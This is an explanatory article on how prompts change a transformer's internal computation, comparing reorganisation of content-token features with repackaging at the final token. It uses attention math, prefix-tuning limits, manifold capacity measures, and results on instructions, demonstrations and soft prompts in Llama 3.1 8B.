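# Where prompts act in a transformer: reorganised content features, repackaging at the final token, and readout alignment

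## The two routes from a prompt to the answer

Prompting means steering a language model through its input text, without changing its weights. Given the phrase "a wonderful striker", the same model answers "positive" when instructed to classify sentiment and "football" when instructed to classify topic. Only the prompt differs between the two runs, so the prompt must change some intermediate step of the computation.

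That can happen in two places. The prompt can change how the model represents the phrase, making its sentiment easier to pick out. Or that representation can stay much the same under both prompts, while the prompt changes which part of it reaches the point where the model produces its answer. Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025) set out these two possibilities in *The Geometry of Prompting* and used them to compare several kinds of prompt. Stating the difference exactly requires describing some of the internal parts of the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models.

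### From tokens to an answer

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it holds a vector of numbers, called the token's state (or "residual stream"). The state starts as an embedding, a fixed vector for that token, and then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the state the output of an attention step, which brings in information from other tokens, and the output of a small feedforward network, which works on each token separately.

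Attention is the only step in which one token's state can affect another's, so any effect of a prompt on a text has to pass through it. Each layer runs several attention heads side by side. A head multiplies the state of token $i$ by three trained matrices, which gives a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It then compares the query of token $i$ with the keys of the tokens up to that point:

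$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{r \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_r/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the query vector. The weights $a_{ij}$ are positive and sum to 1, so the output $o_i$ is a weighted average of values. The query of token $i$ and the key of token $j$ determine how much of token $j$'s value goes into this average. Another trained matrix then maps $o_i$ back into the state of token $i$.

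The condition $j \le i$ is the causal mask. A token can attend to itself and to earlier tokens, never to later ones.

*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines a transformer's output layer as a linear map applied only to the state at the last position of the last layer. This map, called the readout or unembedding matrix, produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. The model converts these scores to probabilities and draws its next token from them. The last token of the input, called the final token from here on, is often just punctuation, such as the colon after "Category". Whatever the model has computed about "a wonderful striker" must reach the colon's state before it can affect the answer.

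The content tokens are the text that the model has to judge, and the task prompt surrounds them. Kirsanov and colleagues worked with three kinds of prompt. An instruction describes the task in words, without solved examples. Theirs introduced a text classification task, listed five emotions as the possible categories, and then gave the sentence followed by "Category:". Demonstrations are solved examples, sentences with their labels, placed before the new sentence in the same format. A soft prompt is a short sequence of vectors, not words, that gradient descent trains for one task while the model stays frozen. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021), these vectors precede the embedded input. Prefix tuning, a stronger related method, trains separate vectors for the prompt positions in every layer.

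### The two hypotheses, and the readout as a separate factor

The first hypothesis, reorganisation, is that a prompt in front of the sentence changes which features the model extracts at the content tokens, making their states easier to sort into the task's classes. Under a sentiment prompt, the states of joyful and angry sentences would be further apart, or more neatly arranged, than without the prompt.

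The second hypothesis, repackaging, is that the content tokens' states contain the useful features with or without the prompt, and that the prompt changes which of these features reach the final token and in what form.

Kirsanov and colleagues treat the readout as another factor that can fail on its own. Suppose the final token's states form five clean clusters, one per emotion. A classifier trained on those states would do well, but the model can still answer wrongly if the readout's direction for "Joy" points at the wrong cluster. Readout alignment is how closely the readout's label directions match the directions that separate the classes.

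The two hypotheses can both be true of one prompt. The model reads out only the final token's state, so a better arrangement of features at the content tokens improves the answer only if it is transferred to the final token. The prompt need not change how that transfer works. Repackaging needs no change at the content tokens. The important question for a given prompt is how much of its effect arises at the content tokens and how much at the final token.

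### One shift of attention, reached by two routes

A small example shows the difference in the formula. It has one attention head at the final token and two content tokens, "wonderful" and "striker", and ignores all other tokens. The key of "wonderful" is (1, 0) and the key of "striker" is (0, 1), where the first number stands for sentiment and the second for topic. Each token's value equals its key, and the factor $\sqrt{d}$ is already absorbed into the query.

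Under a sentiment prompt, the final token's query is (2.2, 0). Its scores with the two keys are 2.2 and 0, whose exponentials are about 9 and 1, so the attention weights are 0.9 for "wonderful" and 0.1 for "striker". Under a topic prompt, the query is (0, 2.2) and the weights swap to 0.1 and 0.9. The output changes from (0.9, 0.1), mostly sentiment, to (0.1, 0.9), mostly topic. This is repackaging, because the prompt changed what the head fetched by changing the query, while both content tokens stayed the same.

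The prompt can also change the content tokens themselves while the query stays fixed at (0, 0, 2.2). Each key now has a third number, which marks whether the token is relevant to the task. Without a prompt, neither token has the mark, so both scores are 0 and the weights are 0.5 and 0.5. With a sentiment prompt, "wonderful" attends to the prompt in an earlier layer and its state picks up the mark, so its key becomes (1, 0, 1). The scores are then 2.2 and 0, and the weights are again 0.9 and 0.1. A topic prompt puts the mark on "striker" instead, and the weights are 0.1 and 0.9.

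Reorganisation can also act through the values, without shifting attention. Suppose a sentiment prompt changes the value of "wonderful" from (1, 0) to (3, 0), and the value of "dreadful", in another sentence, from (−1, 0) to (−3, 0). With equal attention weights, the final token still receives a stronger sentiment signal, and the two words are further apart. This is closer to what Kirsanov and colleagues measured, because marking a word as relevant does not necessarily separate joy from anger.

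In the versions with moving attention, the final token receives exactly the same vector by either route, so neither the answer nor the attention pattern reveals which route the model took. Identifying the route requires examining the content tokens' states or intervening on them.

### Probes, patching and knockout

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a model's states to predict some property, such as the sentiment of the sentence. If the probe succeeds, the states contain the property in a form that a linear boundary can detect. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives the standard caution that high probe accuracy does not mean the model uses the information. In the first version of the example above, a probe could find the topic in the state of "striker" during a sentiment task, even though almost none of that information reaches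 the answer.

Activation patching tests whether a model uses a given state. The researcher records the state, or a part of it such as a query, in one run, inserts it into a second run, and observes what changes. Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) did this with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*. The source prompt asked for the fruit in a list, and the destination prompt asked for the vehicle in a different list. When they copied a head's query at the final token from the source run into the destination run, the head moved its attention from the vehicle to the fruit in the new list. This patch made the same change as the worked example, but in a real model: it changed the query and left the items' states alone.

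The same model also used the other route when the question came before the list. It could evaluate each item as it processed it and store the result in that item's own state, much like the mark on "wonderful". Sen Sharma and colleagues found that both mechanisms ran in parallel in that arrangement, with the stored marks usually dominant. This gives at least one concrete case in which both hypotheses hold at once, though the task was picking items from lists, not classifying sentiment.

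*A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026), drawing on earlier methodological work, treats a patching result as evidence of causal contribution under one particular setup. The result can depend on the source prompt, what is patched and how the output is scored.

Attention knockout blocks chosen tokens from attending to chosen earlier ones, usually over a window of neighbouring layers. It sets the attention scores for those pairs to minus infinity, so their weights become zero. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) applied it to factual recall. Blocking the last token's attention to the subject of the sentence in the middle-upper layers of GPT-2 and GPT-J cut the probability of the model's prediction by up to 60%.

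A small effect is harder to interpret, because knockout measures what the direct connection adds to any indirect routes through other tokens. In the vision-language experiments of *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026), cutting the answer position's direct attention to a question placed last lowered accuracy only from 0.588 to 0.532. Tokens between the question and the answer had already copied some of the question's content, and the answer position could still attend to them.

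### What a prompt can do within one attention layer

The formula also limits how a prompt placed before the content can change attention in a single layer whose inputs are held fixed. Here, fixed inputs means that the query at some position and the keys and values of the content tokens are the same with and without the prompt.

Write $s_j$ for the score of content token $j$. Without the prompt, its weight is $e^{s_j}$ divided by $Z_C$, the sum of such terms over the content. The prompt's tokens add their own terms, $Z_P$ in total, to the denominator. The numerator stays as it was:

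$$a'_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{Z_P + Z_C} = (1-\lambda)\, a_j, \qquad \lambda = \frac{Z_P}{Z_P + Z_C}$$

The prompt takes a share $\lambda$ of the attention, and every content weight shrinks by the same factor, $1-\lambda$. For example, if two content tokens have exponentiated scores of 3 and 1, their weights are 0.75 and 0.25. Adding a prompt token with an exponentiated score of 1 reduces those weights to 0.6 and 0.2 and gives the prompt a weight of 0.2. The ratio between the content weights is still three to one. The head's new output is 0.8 times its old output plus 0.2 times the prompt token's value.

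Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) derived this limit and its consequences in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*. In their example, if "tomato" attends most to "salad" in some context, no prefix can change that in the same layer. The earlier *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (2021) contains a similar form of the mixing equation for the output.

This restriction rules out the worked example's move from 0.9/0.1 to 0.1/0.9 in any layer whose inputs are fixed, because the move inverts a nine-to-one ratio. The first layer's inputs are fixed, apart from any effect of shifted positions, because the final token's query comes from the embedding of a colon and the content tokens' keys come from their own embeddings. Both routes as traced above therefore need at least two layers. One layer writes information about the prompt into the final token or the content tokens,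 and a later layer uses it.

Petrov and colleagues showed the limit in practice with a one-layer, one-head transformer. They trained it to sort ten digits in ascending order, which it did with 91% accuracy. Retraining all its weights to sort in descending order gave 85% accuracy. Prefix tuning for descending order gave 0%, because the head still attended to the smallest digits first.

They then trained a one-layer model with four heads on four tasks at once: sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding one and adding two. Without any indication of which task to do, the model got each right about a quarter of the time. A trained prefix raised accuracy on the chosen task to between 90% and 98%. The prefix's value vector, added at the final input position, pushed the states there into clusters by task. The feedforward network could then select one of several solutions that,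 according to the paper, the heads had computed in parallel. This is also repackaging in the sense used here, but it doesn't require changing the relative attention to the content.

### Why several layers loosen the limit

Once there is a second layer, its inputs already carry the effects of the prompt. Petrov and colleagues worked this out for a simplified pair of attention layers with nothing in between, and a prefix consisting of one vector. Let $\mu$ be the value of that prefix vector, $t_i$ the output of the first layer at token $i$ without the prefix, and $\alpha_i$ the share of attention that token $i$ gives to the prefix. With the prefix, token $i$ leaves the first layer as $(1-\alpha_i)\,t_i + \alpha_i\,\mu$. Let $H$ be the matrix that combines the second layer's query and key matrices. The second layer's score between tokens $i$ and $j$, up to a constant factor, is then

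$$(1-\alpha_i)(1-\alpha_j)\, t_i^\top H t_j \;+\; \alpha_i(1-\alpha_j)\, \mu^\top H t_j \;+\; (1-\alpha_i)\alpha_j\, t_i^\top H \mu \;+\; \alpha_i\alpha_j\, \mu^\top H \mu$$

Let $i$ be the final token and $j$ a content token. The term $t_i^\top H t_j$ is the original match between them, scaled down. In $\mu^\top H t_j$, the final token's query carries the trace of the prompt and is matched with an unaltered content feature, which is the repackaging route. In $t_i^\top H \mu$, the content token's key carries the trace and is matched with the ordinary query, which is the reorganisation route. This second term can favour "wonderful" over "striker" only if the two words attended to the prompt by different amounts, since $\alpha_j$ is the only part that varies between content tokens. The remaining term, $\mu^\top H \mu$, needs a trace in both the query and the key. Even this simplified model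 therefore contains both routes, and in general both are active together.

None of this changes $H$. A prompt can exploit matches between features that training has built into the weights, but it cannot install new ones as retraining can. Petrov and colleagues found signs of this in a deeper, 40-layer toy model. With a prefix, the model learned to sort a sequence and add one to each element with 93% accuracy, combining skills it already had. On a counting task that required new skills, accuracy stayed at 1%. They note that these are toy problems and that it remained unclear how far the limits apply to large pretrained models.

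*A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) later clarified the scope of the result by stating it as a comparison of the same layer with and without its prefix, given the same inputs. This compares the prompted model with the unprompted one only at the lowest layer with a prefix, because prefixes in lower layers change the queries, keys and values in the layers above. The result is therefore compatible with the report in *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) that prefix tuning alters attention patterns considerably in practice, and more so as the prefix gets longer.

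Fixed ratios among content tokens also do not limit what a layer can output. Hsu and Lai (2026) proved in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* that a single attention layer with random, untrained weights can approximate any function in a broad class of continuous functions, given a suitable soft prompt. Their prompt works like a table of stored examples. The layer weights each prompt token by its similarity to a query from the content, then outputs the weighted average of the answers stored in those tokens.

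A similar but unwanted effect can occur with ordinary text. When $\lambda$ is close to 1, the content contributes almost nothing to the head's output. Yu and colleagues proved a similar result for whole transformers, showing that if a prompt is much longer than the task, then with high probability the model gives the same answer to every query of the same length with the same last token.

### A prompt after the content cannot change the content's states

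The discussion so far assumes that the prompt comes before the content. If it comes after, the causal mask prevents the content tokens from attending to it, so the prompt can't affect the answer by changing how those tokens are represented.

The argument goes layer by layer. At the start, a content token's state depends only on the token and its position. Suppose that at some layer the states of all tokens up to position $i$ are independent of everything after $i$. In the next layer, token $i$ attends only to those tokens, and its feedforward network works on token $i$ alone, so its new state is also independent of later tokens. The same therefore holds at every layer. A question, instruction or trained vector that follows the content cannot change any content token's state, however large the model or well chosen the prompt. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) makes the same argument about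 multiple-choice questions. When the answer options precede the passage, the options' states cannot contain information about the passage.

A prompt placed after the content can affect only the tokens that follow the content, including the final token. It therefore can't reorganise the content's features, but it can change how they are repackaged at the final token and how well the result fits the readout. Repeating the content after the prompt would avoid this restriction, because the prompt can affect the tokens of the second copy. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) found that trained vectors inserted between the input and the output performed worse than vectors placed before the input, where they could also affect the input's states. This is consistent with the restriction hurting performance.

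A prompt placed after the content has the advantage that its tokens can attend to the content, so their keys and values depend on the text, whereas those of a prompt placed first are the same for every text. For this reason, Petrov and colleagues do not extend all their conclusions to prompts and soft prompts at the end of the input, and they leave open whether that position is more expressive.

Kirsanov and colleagues put the instructions, solved examples and soft prompts before the sentence, and only the word "Category" and a colon after it. All three kinds of prompt could act through either route or both, so identifying the routes involved required measurements at the content tokens as well as the final token.

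## Measuring separability at the content tokens and at the final token

Kirsanov and colleagues tested for the two routes by measuring how easily a linear boundary could separate the classes at the content tokens and at the final token. They did this at every layer, comparing the same sentences under different prompts. Reorganisation should raise separability at the content tokens, while repackaging alone should raise it only at the final token.

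### The two sets of states

The main experiments used the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers and represents each token with 4,096 numbers. The test set had 500 sentences, 100 for each of five emotions. Every sentence also had a topic label and an intent label, so the researchers could regroup the same hidden states by topic and measure how a sentiment prompt affected topic separability.

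The content-token measurement averaged the states of the sentence's own tokens, excluding the prompt's, to get one vector per sentence at each layer. The final token needed no averaging because the state of the colon after "Category" is already a single vector. The control was the sentence with only "Text:" before it and "Category:" after it.

Averaging is useful because sentences differ in length, a model of this type has no token reserved for summarising them, and the evidence of an emotion may lie in several words. Kirsanov and colleagues expected features specific to single words to cancel out in the average and features common to the whole sentence to remain. The model could also compute something similar, since an attention head that gives every content token the same weight outputs a linear function of their average state.

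But a head can also concentrate on one token, and the average hides changes that such a head would pick up. Suppose a prompt adds a mark of size 1 to one token out of 20, which moves the average by only 0.05. If the tokens also vary independently along the same direction, with a standard deviation of 1, their average varies by about 0.22 from sentence to sentence, and the mark is lost in that noise. A head that gave the marked token 0.9 of its attention would still pick up most of the mark. A change of size 1 on all 20 tokens moves the average by 1, so the method detects changes more easily when many tokens share them. Changes of opposite sign on different tokens cancel out in the average.

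The prompt may therefore reorganise content features even if separability at the content tokens stays flat, and an increase there doesn't show that the improvement reached the final token. An increase at the final token could come from reorganised content features or from repackaging at that token, so telling them apart requires comparing the two sites layer by layer.

### From point clouds to a critical dimension

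Kirsanov and colleagues measured separability with manifold capacity. Here a "manifold" is just the cloud of points that belong to one class, rather than the usual smooth surface. At a given layer and site, the 100 joyful sentences form one cloud in 4,096 dimensions, the 100 angry sentences form another, and so on for $P = 5$ clouds.

Manifold capacity measures how few dimensions are enough for a linear boundary to separate these clouds. Testing for a boundary in the full space would tell us little, because 500 points in 4,096 dimensions almost always have a perfect one, even when labels are assigned at random.

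The procedure starts by picking one class, say joy, and labelling its points $+1$ and all other points $-1$. Five classes give five such one-versus-rest labellings. Next, a matrix $S$ of random Gaussian numbers projects all 500 points from 4,096 dimensions down to $D$ dimensions. The test is whether some linear boundary in this smaller space still puts every joyful sentence on one side and every other sentence on the other. Repeating this with new random matrices and randomly chosen classes gives the probability of success:

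$$F(D) = \Pr_{S,\,\mu}\big[\text{some } w \neq 0 \text{ satisfies } y_i^{\mu}\, w \cdot S x_i \ge 0 \text{ for all } i\big]$$

Here $x_i$ is the vector for sentence $i$, $\mu$ is the chosen class, and $y_i^{\mu}$ is $+1$ if the sentence belongs to that class and $-1$ if not. The probability is near 0 when $D$ is very small and climbs towards 1 as $D$ grows. Kirsanov and colleagues take the critical dimension $D^*$ to be the inflection point of this climb, and define capacity as

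$$\alpha = \frac{P}{D^*}$$

If five classes need 20 dimensions, the capacity is 5/20 = 0.25. If a prompt rearranges the states so that 10 dimensions are enough, the capacity doubles to 0.5.

A two-dimensional example shows why random projection distinguishes between arrangements that are all perfectly separable. If class A lies at (1, 1) and (1, −1) and class B at (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), a vertical line separates them. When the four points are projected onto a random line through the origin, the classes stay on opposite sides of the origin only if that line is within 45 degrees of the horizontal, which happens half the time. If the second coordinates are ±0.1 instead of ±1, the classes stay apart for about 94% of random lines. The gap between the classes is the same in both cases, but classes with less vertical spread are more likely to remain separable after projection.

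Running thousands of projections is slow, and there is a formula that avoids it. First flip the sign of every point labelled $-1$. A boundary then separates the classes if one vector $w$ has a positive product with all the resulting points. These points span a cone, which consists of all their sums with non-negative weights. Chun, Polo and Chung (2026), in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, give the critical dimension, which they write $N^*$, as

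$$N^* = \mathbb{E}_t\, \lVert \Pi(t) \rVert^2$$

where $t$ is a random Gaussian vector and $\Pi(t)$ is the point of the cone nearest to it. For a flat subspace of $k$ dimensions this average is exactly $k$, so the formula extends the idea of dimension to cones. A wide cone has a larger value than a narrow one. In the four-point example, the cone is 90 degrees wide with second coordinates of ±1 and about 11 degrees wide with ±0.1.

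Projecting the space onto $D$ dimensions discards the remaining directions. If some vector in the cone lies entirely within the discarded directions, the projection maps a positive combination of the points to zero, and separation fails. For a random projection, this becomes unlikely once $D$ is clearly larger than $N^*$.

### Where the measure comes from, and its range

The theory began with work by Thomas Cover in 1965, and by Elizabeth Gardner and Bernard Derrida in 1988, on how many points a perceptron, a single linear classifier, can separate per dimension. In *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (2017), SueYeon Chung, Daniel Lee and Haim Sompolinsky extended the question to clouds of points. They had neuroscience in mind, so each cloud was the set of responses that a population of neurons gives to one object seen from different angles or in different positions.

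Their theory did not handle clouds whose positions and shapes are correlated with each other, which is common in real data. *Geometry Linked to Untangling Efficiency Reveals Structure and Computation in Neural Populations* (Chou, Kim and colleagues, 2024) removed that restriction and the assumption of random labels. Its formula works directly on the recorded points and a chosen set of labellings, such as one-versus-rest. It defines the critical dimension slightly differently from Kirsanov and colleagues, as the smallest dimension at which at least half of the random projections stay separable.

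Cohen, Chung and colleagues, in *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks* (2020), put the maximum capacity at 2, reached when every cloud shrinks to a single point. That result is for large numbers of clouds with random labels, so it is only a guide for five classes. The result also gives a rough floor of 0.02. If the labels had nothing to do with the states, the 500 sentences would behave like 500 unrelated points, which need about 250 dimensions, and the capacity would be five classes divided by 250.

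The floor depends on the number of sentences, because more points per class make the test harder, so capacities from datasets of different sizes are not directly comparable. Kirsanov and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same 500 sentences for every prompt they compared. In several datasets, Chou and colleagues recomputed capacity with shuffled labels to check that a rise in capacity came from the classes and not from a general change in the points.

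### Dimension, radius and alignment

Capacity can rise for several reasons, and a few companion measures help to tell them apart. Chou and colleagues derived an approximation in terms of an effective dimension $D$ and an effective radius $R$, both computed from the points that constrain the boundary, much like the support vectors of a support vector machine:

$$\alpha \approx \frac{1 + R^{-2}}{D}$$

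Here $R$ is the cloud's radius divided by the distance from its centre to the origin. With $R = 1$ and a dimension of $D = 8$, the capacity is about 0.25. Halving $D$ to 4 raises it to 0.5, and so does shrinking $R$ to 0.58 with $D$ still at 8. The approximation overestimated capacity in all of their datasets because it leaves out part of the effect of correlations between clouds.

Kirsanov and colleagues replaced these effective quantities with simpler ones that are easier to picture. For dimension they used the participation ratio, which measures how evenly a cloud spreads over its directions of variation. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the cloud's $i$-th principal direction, then

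$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

For variances of 4, 1 and 1, the participation ratio is 36/18 = 2. Three equal variances give 3, and a cloud that lies along a single line gives 1. The ratio does not measure the cloud's overall size. If the largest variance grows from 4 to 40 while the others stay at 1, the ratio falls from 2 to about 1.1, although the cloud has not shrunk in any direction. So a lower participation ratio can mean either that a prompt compressed the unhelpful variation within a class or that it stretched the class along one direction.

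Their radius is the largest distance between any two points of a cloud, averaged over the clouds. A single unusual sentence can determine the largest distance for its class. The radius also depends on scale. Doubling every state doubles the radius but leaves capacity unchanged, because no point crosses a boundary through the origin.

The remaining measures describe how the clouds lie relative to each other and to the origin. Axes alignment is the correlation between the directions in which different clouds vary. Centre-axes alignment is the correlation between a cloud's directions of variation and the direction of its own centre from the origin. Suppose a cloud is centred at (3, 0). If it varies only along the first coordinate, its points lie closer to the origin or further away, but they stay on the same side of a boundary through the origin unless they pass the origin itself. Variation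 along the second coordinate spreads the points sideways, towards possible boundaries.

The effect of aligned axes is harder to predict. *Linear Classification of Neural Manifolds with Correlated Variability* (Wakhloo, Sussman and Chung, 2022) found that for spherical clouds, correlated centres have the same effect as moving the clouds closer together, while correlated axes have the same effect as shrinking their radii. Aligned axes should therefore raise capacity, and Chou and colleagues list them among the changes that do so. But in a test with pairs of synthetic clouds, *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) found that higher axis alignment went with lower capacity. Whether a change in alignment is an improvement therefore depends on the rest of the arrangement.

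These simpler measures also have a drawback, because the formula above links capacity to the effective dimension and radius, not to the participation ratio and the largest distance. When Kirsanov and colleagues attribute a rise in capacity to a fall in dimension, their evidence is that the two changed together. The theory makes this explanation plausible, but the numbers they plot don't determine how much capacity should rise.

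### Capacity compared with a linear probe

A more familiar measure of separability is the accuracy of a linear probe on states it was not trained on. Once accuracy is close to 100%, it no longer reflects improvements in separability. In the four-point example, shrinking the second coordinates from ±1 to ±0.1 raises the share of successful projections from 50% to 94%, but a probe would be perfect in both cases.

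In a study of step-by-step reasoning, Chun and colleagues compared capacity and probe accuracy on the same states of Ministral 3 8B Reasoning as it evaluated nested true-or-false expressions one node at a time. At layer 20, the capacity for a node's answer rose sharply just before the model wrote that answer, then fell almost to the random baseline. A probe for the same answer stayed above 90% accurate while the model worked through the next two nodes. Capacity rose again, less strongly, when solving a later node required the answer.

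They interpret high probe accuracy as retention, meaning the information is still somewhere in the state, and high capacity as readiness, meaning the state's geometry makes the information available for the next computation. The timing supports this reading. Capacity for earlier answers rose even when the prompt stopped the model from writing those answers out again, so the rise was not just preparation for outputting a word. But timing alone doesn't establish that the later computation needs the high-capacity arrangement.

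Capacity also has the practical advantage of requiring no training, whereas probe accuracy depends on the choice of classifier, its regularisation and the train-test split. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (Chou, Le and colleagues, 2025) draws a related contrast between capacity, which averages over random projections, and the margin of a support vector machine, which describes the worst case for separating the classes.

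Capacity is stricter than a probe in one respect, because each projection must separate every point. If a few of the 100 joyful sentences could just as well express surprise, a probe's accuracy drops by a few percentage points at most. But those sentences may also lie deep inside another emotion's cloud, which would raise the critical dimension for the whole class. This could happen in the main dataset, because another language model wrote the sentences under instructions to convey each emotion without naming it. Capacity also has no held-out test, so a boundary that separates the sampled sentences may not separate new ones.

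### Stretching and shifting the states

Applying the same transformation to all states also affects the measures differently. Suppose an invertible matrix $A$ changes every state from $x$ to $Ax$. Because $w \cdot x = (A^{-\top} w) \cdot Ax$, every linear boundary has an exact counterpart after the transformation, so linear separability in the full space is unchanged. An ideal probe would reach the same accuracy, although regularisation can make a trained probe somewhat more or less accurate.

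An invertible linear map can change capacity a great deal. For example, squeezing the second coordinate from ±1 to ±0.1 raised the success rate from 50% to 94%. Stretching or squeezing some directions more than others affects capacity because it changes how much of the projected variation separates the classes. Rotations and uniform rescaling have no effect, since the random projections treat all directions alike.

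A prompt that triples the sentiment component of every state adds no information about sentiment, and it might not improve the accuracy of a probe that was already accurate. But because the model's weights stay fixed, the stronger component can have more influence on later layers. Capacity does change, so it is better suited to detecting this kind of reorganisation. However, a model does not read its states along random directions. An attention head may have weights tuned to a faint direction that contributes little to capacity, making the feature readily available to that head.

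Shifts cause a different problem because the boundaries in the definition of $F(D)$ have no offset and must pass through the origin. If we add 3 to every first coordinate in the flatter version of the four points, class A moves to 4 and class B to 2. A vertical line at 3 still separates them perfectly, but no line through the origin does. This shift doesn't affect a probe with an offset term, but it makes the capacity test fail even without a projection.

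With 500 sentences in 4,096 dimensions, a shift will rarely make the classes inseparable in the full space, but it can still change the critical dimension. A prompt could add the same vector to every sentence, such as a general mark for "text to classify", and so change the capacity without moving any sentence relative to another. Requiring the boundary to pass through the origin is less artificial at the end of the network, because the readout is a linear map and the boundary at which it scores "Joy" and "Anger" equally also passes through the origin of the space it reads.

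### Separability is not use

Both measures group states by the correct label and quantify how linearly separable the groups are. Neither involves the model's later layers, so high capacity, like high probe accuracy, does not mean that the model uses this separability.

A link between capacity and behaviour would strengthen the case, and there is some evidence of one in animals. Hu, Temiz and colleagues (2026), in *Representational learning by optimization of neural manifolds in an olfactory memory network*, trained zebrafish to tell odours apart and recorded activity in a brain area that processes smell. Capacity in that area predicted how well individual fish discriminated between the odours. This is a correlation, and Chou and colleagues note that establishing a causal link between geometry and behaviour will require perturbing the activity. The equivalent experiment in a prompted language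 model is activation patching at the content tokens or the final token.

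## What instructions, examples and soft prompts changed in the capacity study

Kirsanov and colleagues' evidence about the two routes is purely geometric, because they did no patching. Solved examples raised capacity at both the content tokens and the final token. Instructions raised it almost only at the final token, and soft prompts acted mainly in the later layers. All three kinds of prompt can reach similar accuracy, so comparing answers alone would not have revealed these differences.

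### The sentences and the prompts

Kirsanov and colleagues found no suitable public dataset with several kinds of label per sentence, so they had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write one. Every sentence has a sentiment (joy, sadness, fear, anger or surprise), a topic (entertainment, politics, health, sports or technology) and an intent (literal, idiomatic, metaphorical, sarcastic or humorous). For example, "Tomorrow's blood test results might reveal something I'm not prepared to handle" has the labels fear, health and literal.

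Claude wrote the sentences in batches of ten. One batch might contain two sentences per emotion, all humorous and about technology. Other batches varied the topic or the intent and fixed the other two labels. Each request also specified a random tense and grammatical person, and required at least one sentence to meet an extra condition, such as sounding like a tweet. Half of the 1,000 sentences supplied the solved examples and the training data for soft prompts, and the other half were the test set.

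The researchers used 1 to 40 demonstrations, spread as evenly as possible over the task's classes, and averaged the results over three random seeds. They labelled the demonstrations in three ways: with the correct category words, with an abstract letter for each category, or with the category words consistently swapped, so that every joyful sentence might be labelled "Anger".

The soft prompts had 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 vectors. Each vector started as a copy of the embedding of the word "Category", and training ran for 30 passes over the 500 training sentences. Kirsanov and colleagues saved 50 intermediate versions to track how capacity changed during training. The number of vectors made no significant difference to final accuracy, so they mainly report results for the five-vector version.

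The researchers repeated the work on the base version of Gemma 2 2B, a smaller model from Google with 26 layers. They also ran the main single-task experiments on two public datasets: AG News, which has four categories of news, and TREC, which sorts questions by the kind of answer they need. The text in these datasets was not generated by a language model for the study, but each dataset has only one set of labels, so the cross-task results rely on the synthetic sentences.

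An answer counted as correct only if the first token of the right label outscored every other token in the vocabulary. The instruction was more accurate than five or fewer demonstrations but less accurate than larger sets, though accuracy soon levelled off as the number of demonstrations grew. Soft prompts were consistently more accurate than demonstrations.

### Examples changed the content tokens, instructions hardly did

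At the content tokens, examples raised the capacity for sentiment in Llama's early and middle layers, with a peak around layer 12, and adding more examples raised it further. The cloud for each emotion had a lower participation ratio, and the clouds were better arranged relative to each other. The instruction left capacity close to that of the raw sentence.

Surprisingly, labelling the examples with letters or swapped words gave nearly the same geometry as labelling them correctly. Kirsanov and colleagues conclude that the content tokens respond mainly to samples of the input text, and much less to how texts are mapped to labels.

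That conclusion goes a little further than the comparison allows. All three labelling schemes keep joyful sentences together under one label and angry sentences under another, and a model could use this grouping whatever the labels are. The result shows that the labels need not be meaningful or correct, but not whether the grouping matters. Giving each example a random label would break up the groups, and in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), this reduced accuracy only marginally. That agrees with the broader conclusion, but accuracy measures the model's answers, not the content tokens' states.

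### Both kinds of text prompt changed the final token

At the final token, the instruction clearly raised capacity above the raw control from about layer 8 through the last layer. We would expect this pattern from repackaging, since the content tokens had barely changed, although the content-token average could hide a change confined to a few words.

In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) found a related effect in three language models and three models that also process images. They measured distances between final-token states instead of capacity. The states clustered more clearly by an attribute, such as the emotion of a story, when the instruction was about that attribute than when it was about a different one, especially in the top layers.

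Demonstrations raised final-token capacity more than the instruction did, even when there were only a couple of them and accuracy was still lower than with the instruction. The extra separability did not make the answers more accurate, which Kirsanov and colleagues attribute to poor readout alignment.

The labelling scheme affected capacity much more at the final token than at the content tokens. Letter labels gave a much lower final-token capacity than category words, while swapped words gave about the same capacity as correct ones. The difference between letters and words is perhaps the study's best evidence for repackaging. The content tokens were about equally separable with both, so the difference probably arose in what the final token collected or in how the model processed it there.

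Higher capacity in the last few layers can partly result from the model having chosen different words, because the final token's state is by then close to the model's answer. If one prompt makes the model answer "Joy" to some sentences and "Anger" to others, the states have to differ along the directions that the readout uses. This explanation is less convincing for the rise at layer 8, which is 24 layers before the end.

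### Helping one task and hindering another

Three sets of labels and a prompt for each task give nine combinations of prompt and grouping. The prompt matches the grouping in three of them, as when the model classifies sentiment and the researchers measure the capacity for sentiment, but not in the other six. Kirsanov and colleagues divided each capacity by its value for the raw sentence so that they could compare the three sets of labels despite their different starting points.

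At the content tokens, demonstrations for one task also made the classes of the other tasks easier to separate. For instance, examples with topic labels raised the capacity for sentiment. The gains were smaller than with examples for the matching task but varied across layers in a similar way. The instruction had a much weaker effect.

The same thing happened at the final token in the earlier layers, but the effect reversed in the late layers, where adding more demonstrations for one task lowered the capacity for the others. Capacity for the matching task was clearly higher from layer 12 to the end. Kirsanov and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, in which the model sacrifices features of irrelevant tasks as it prepares its output.

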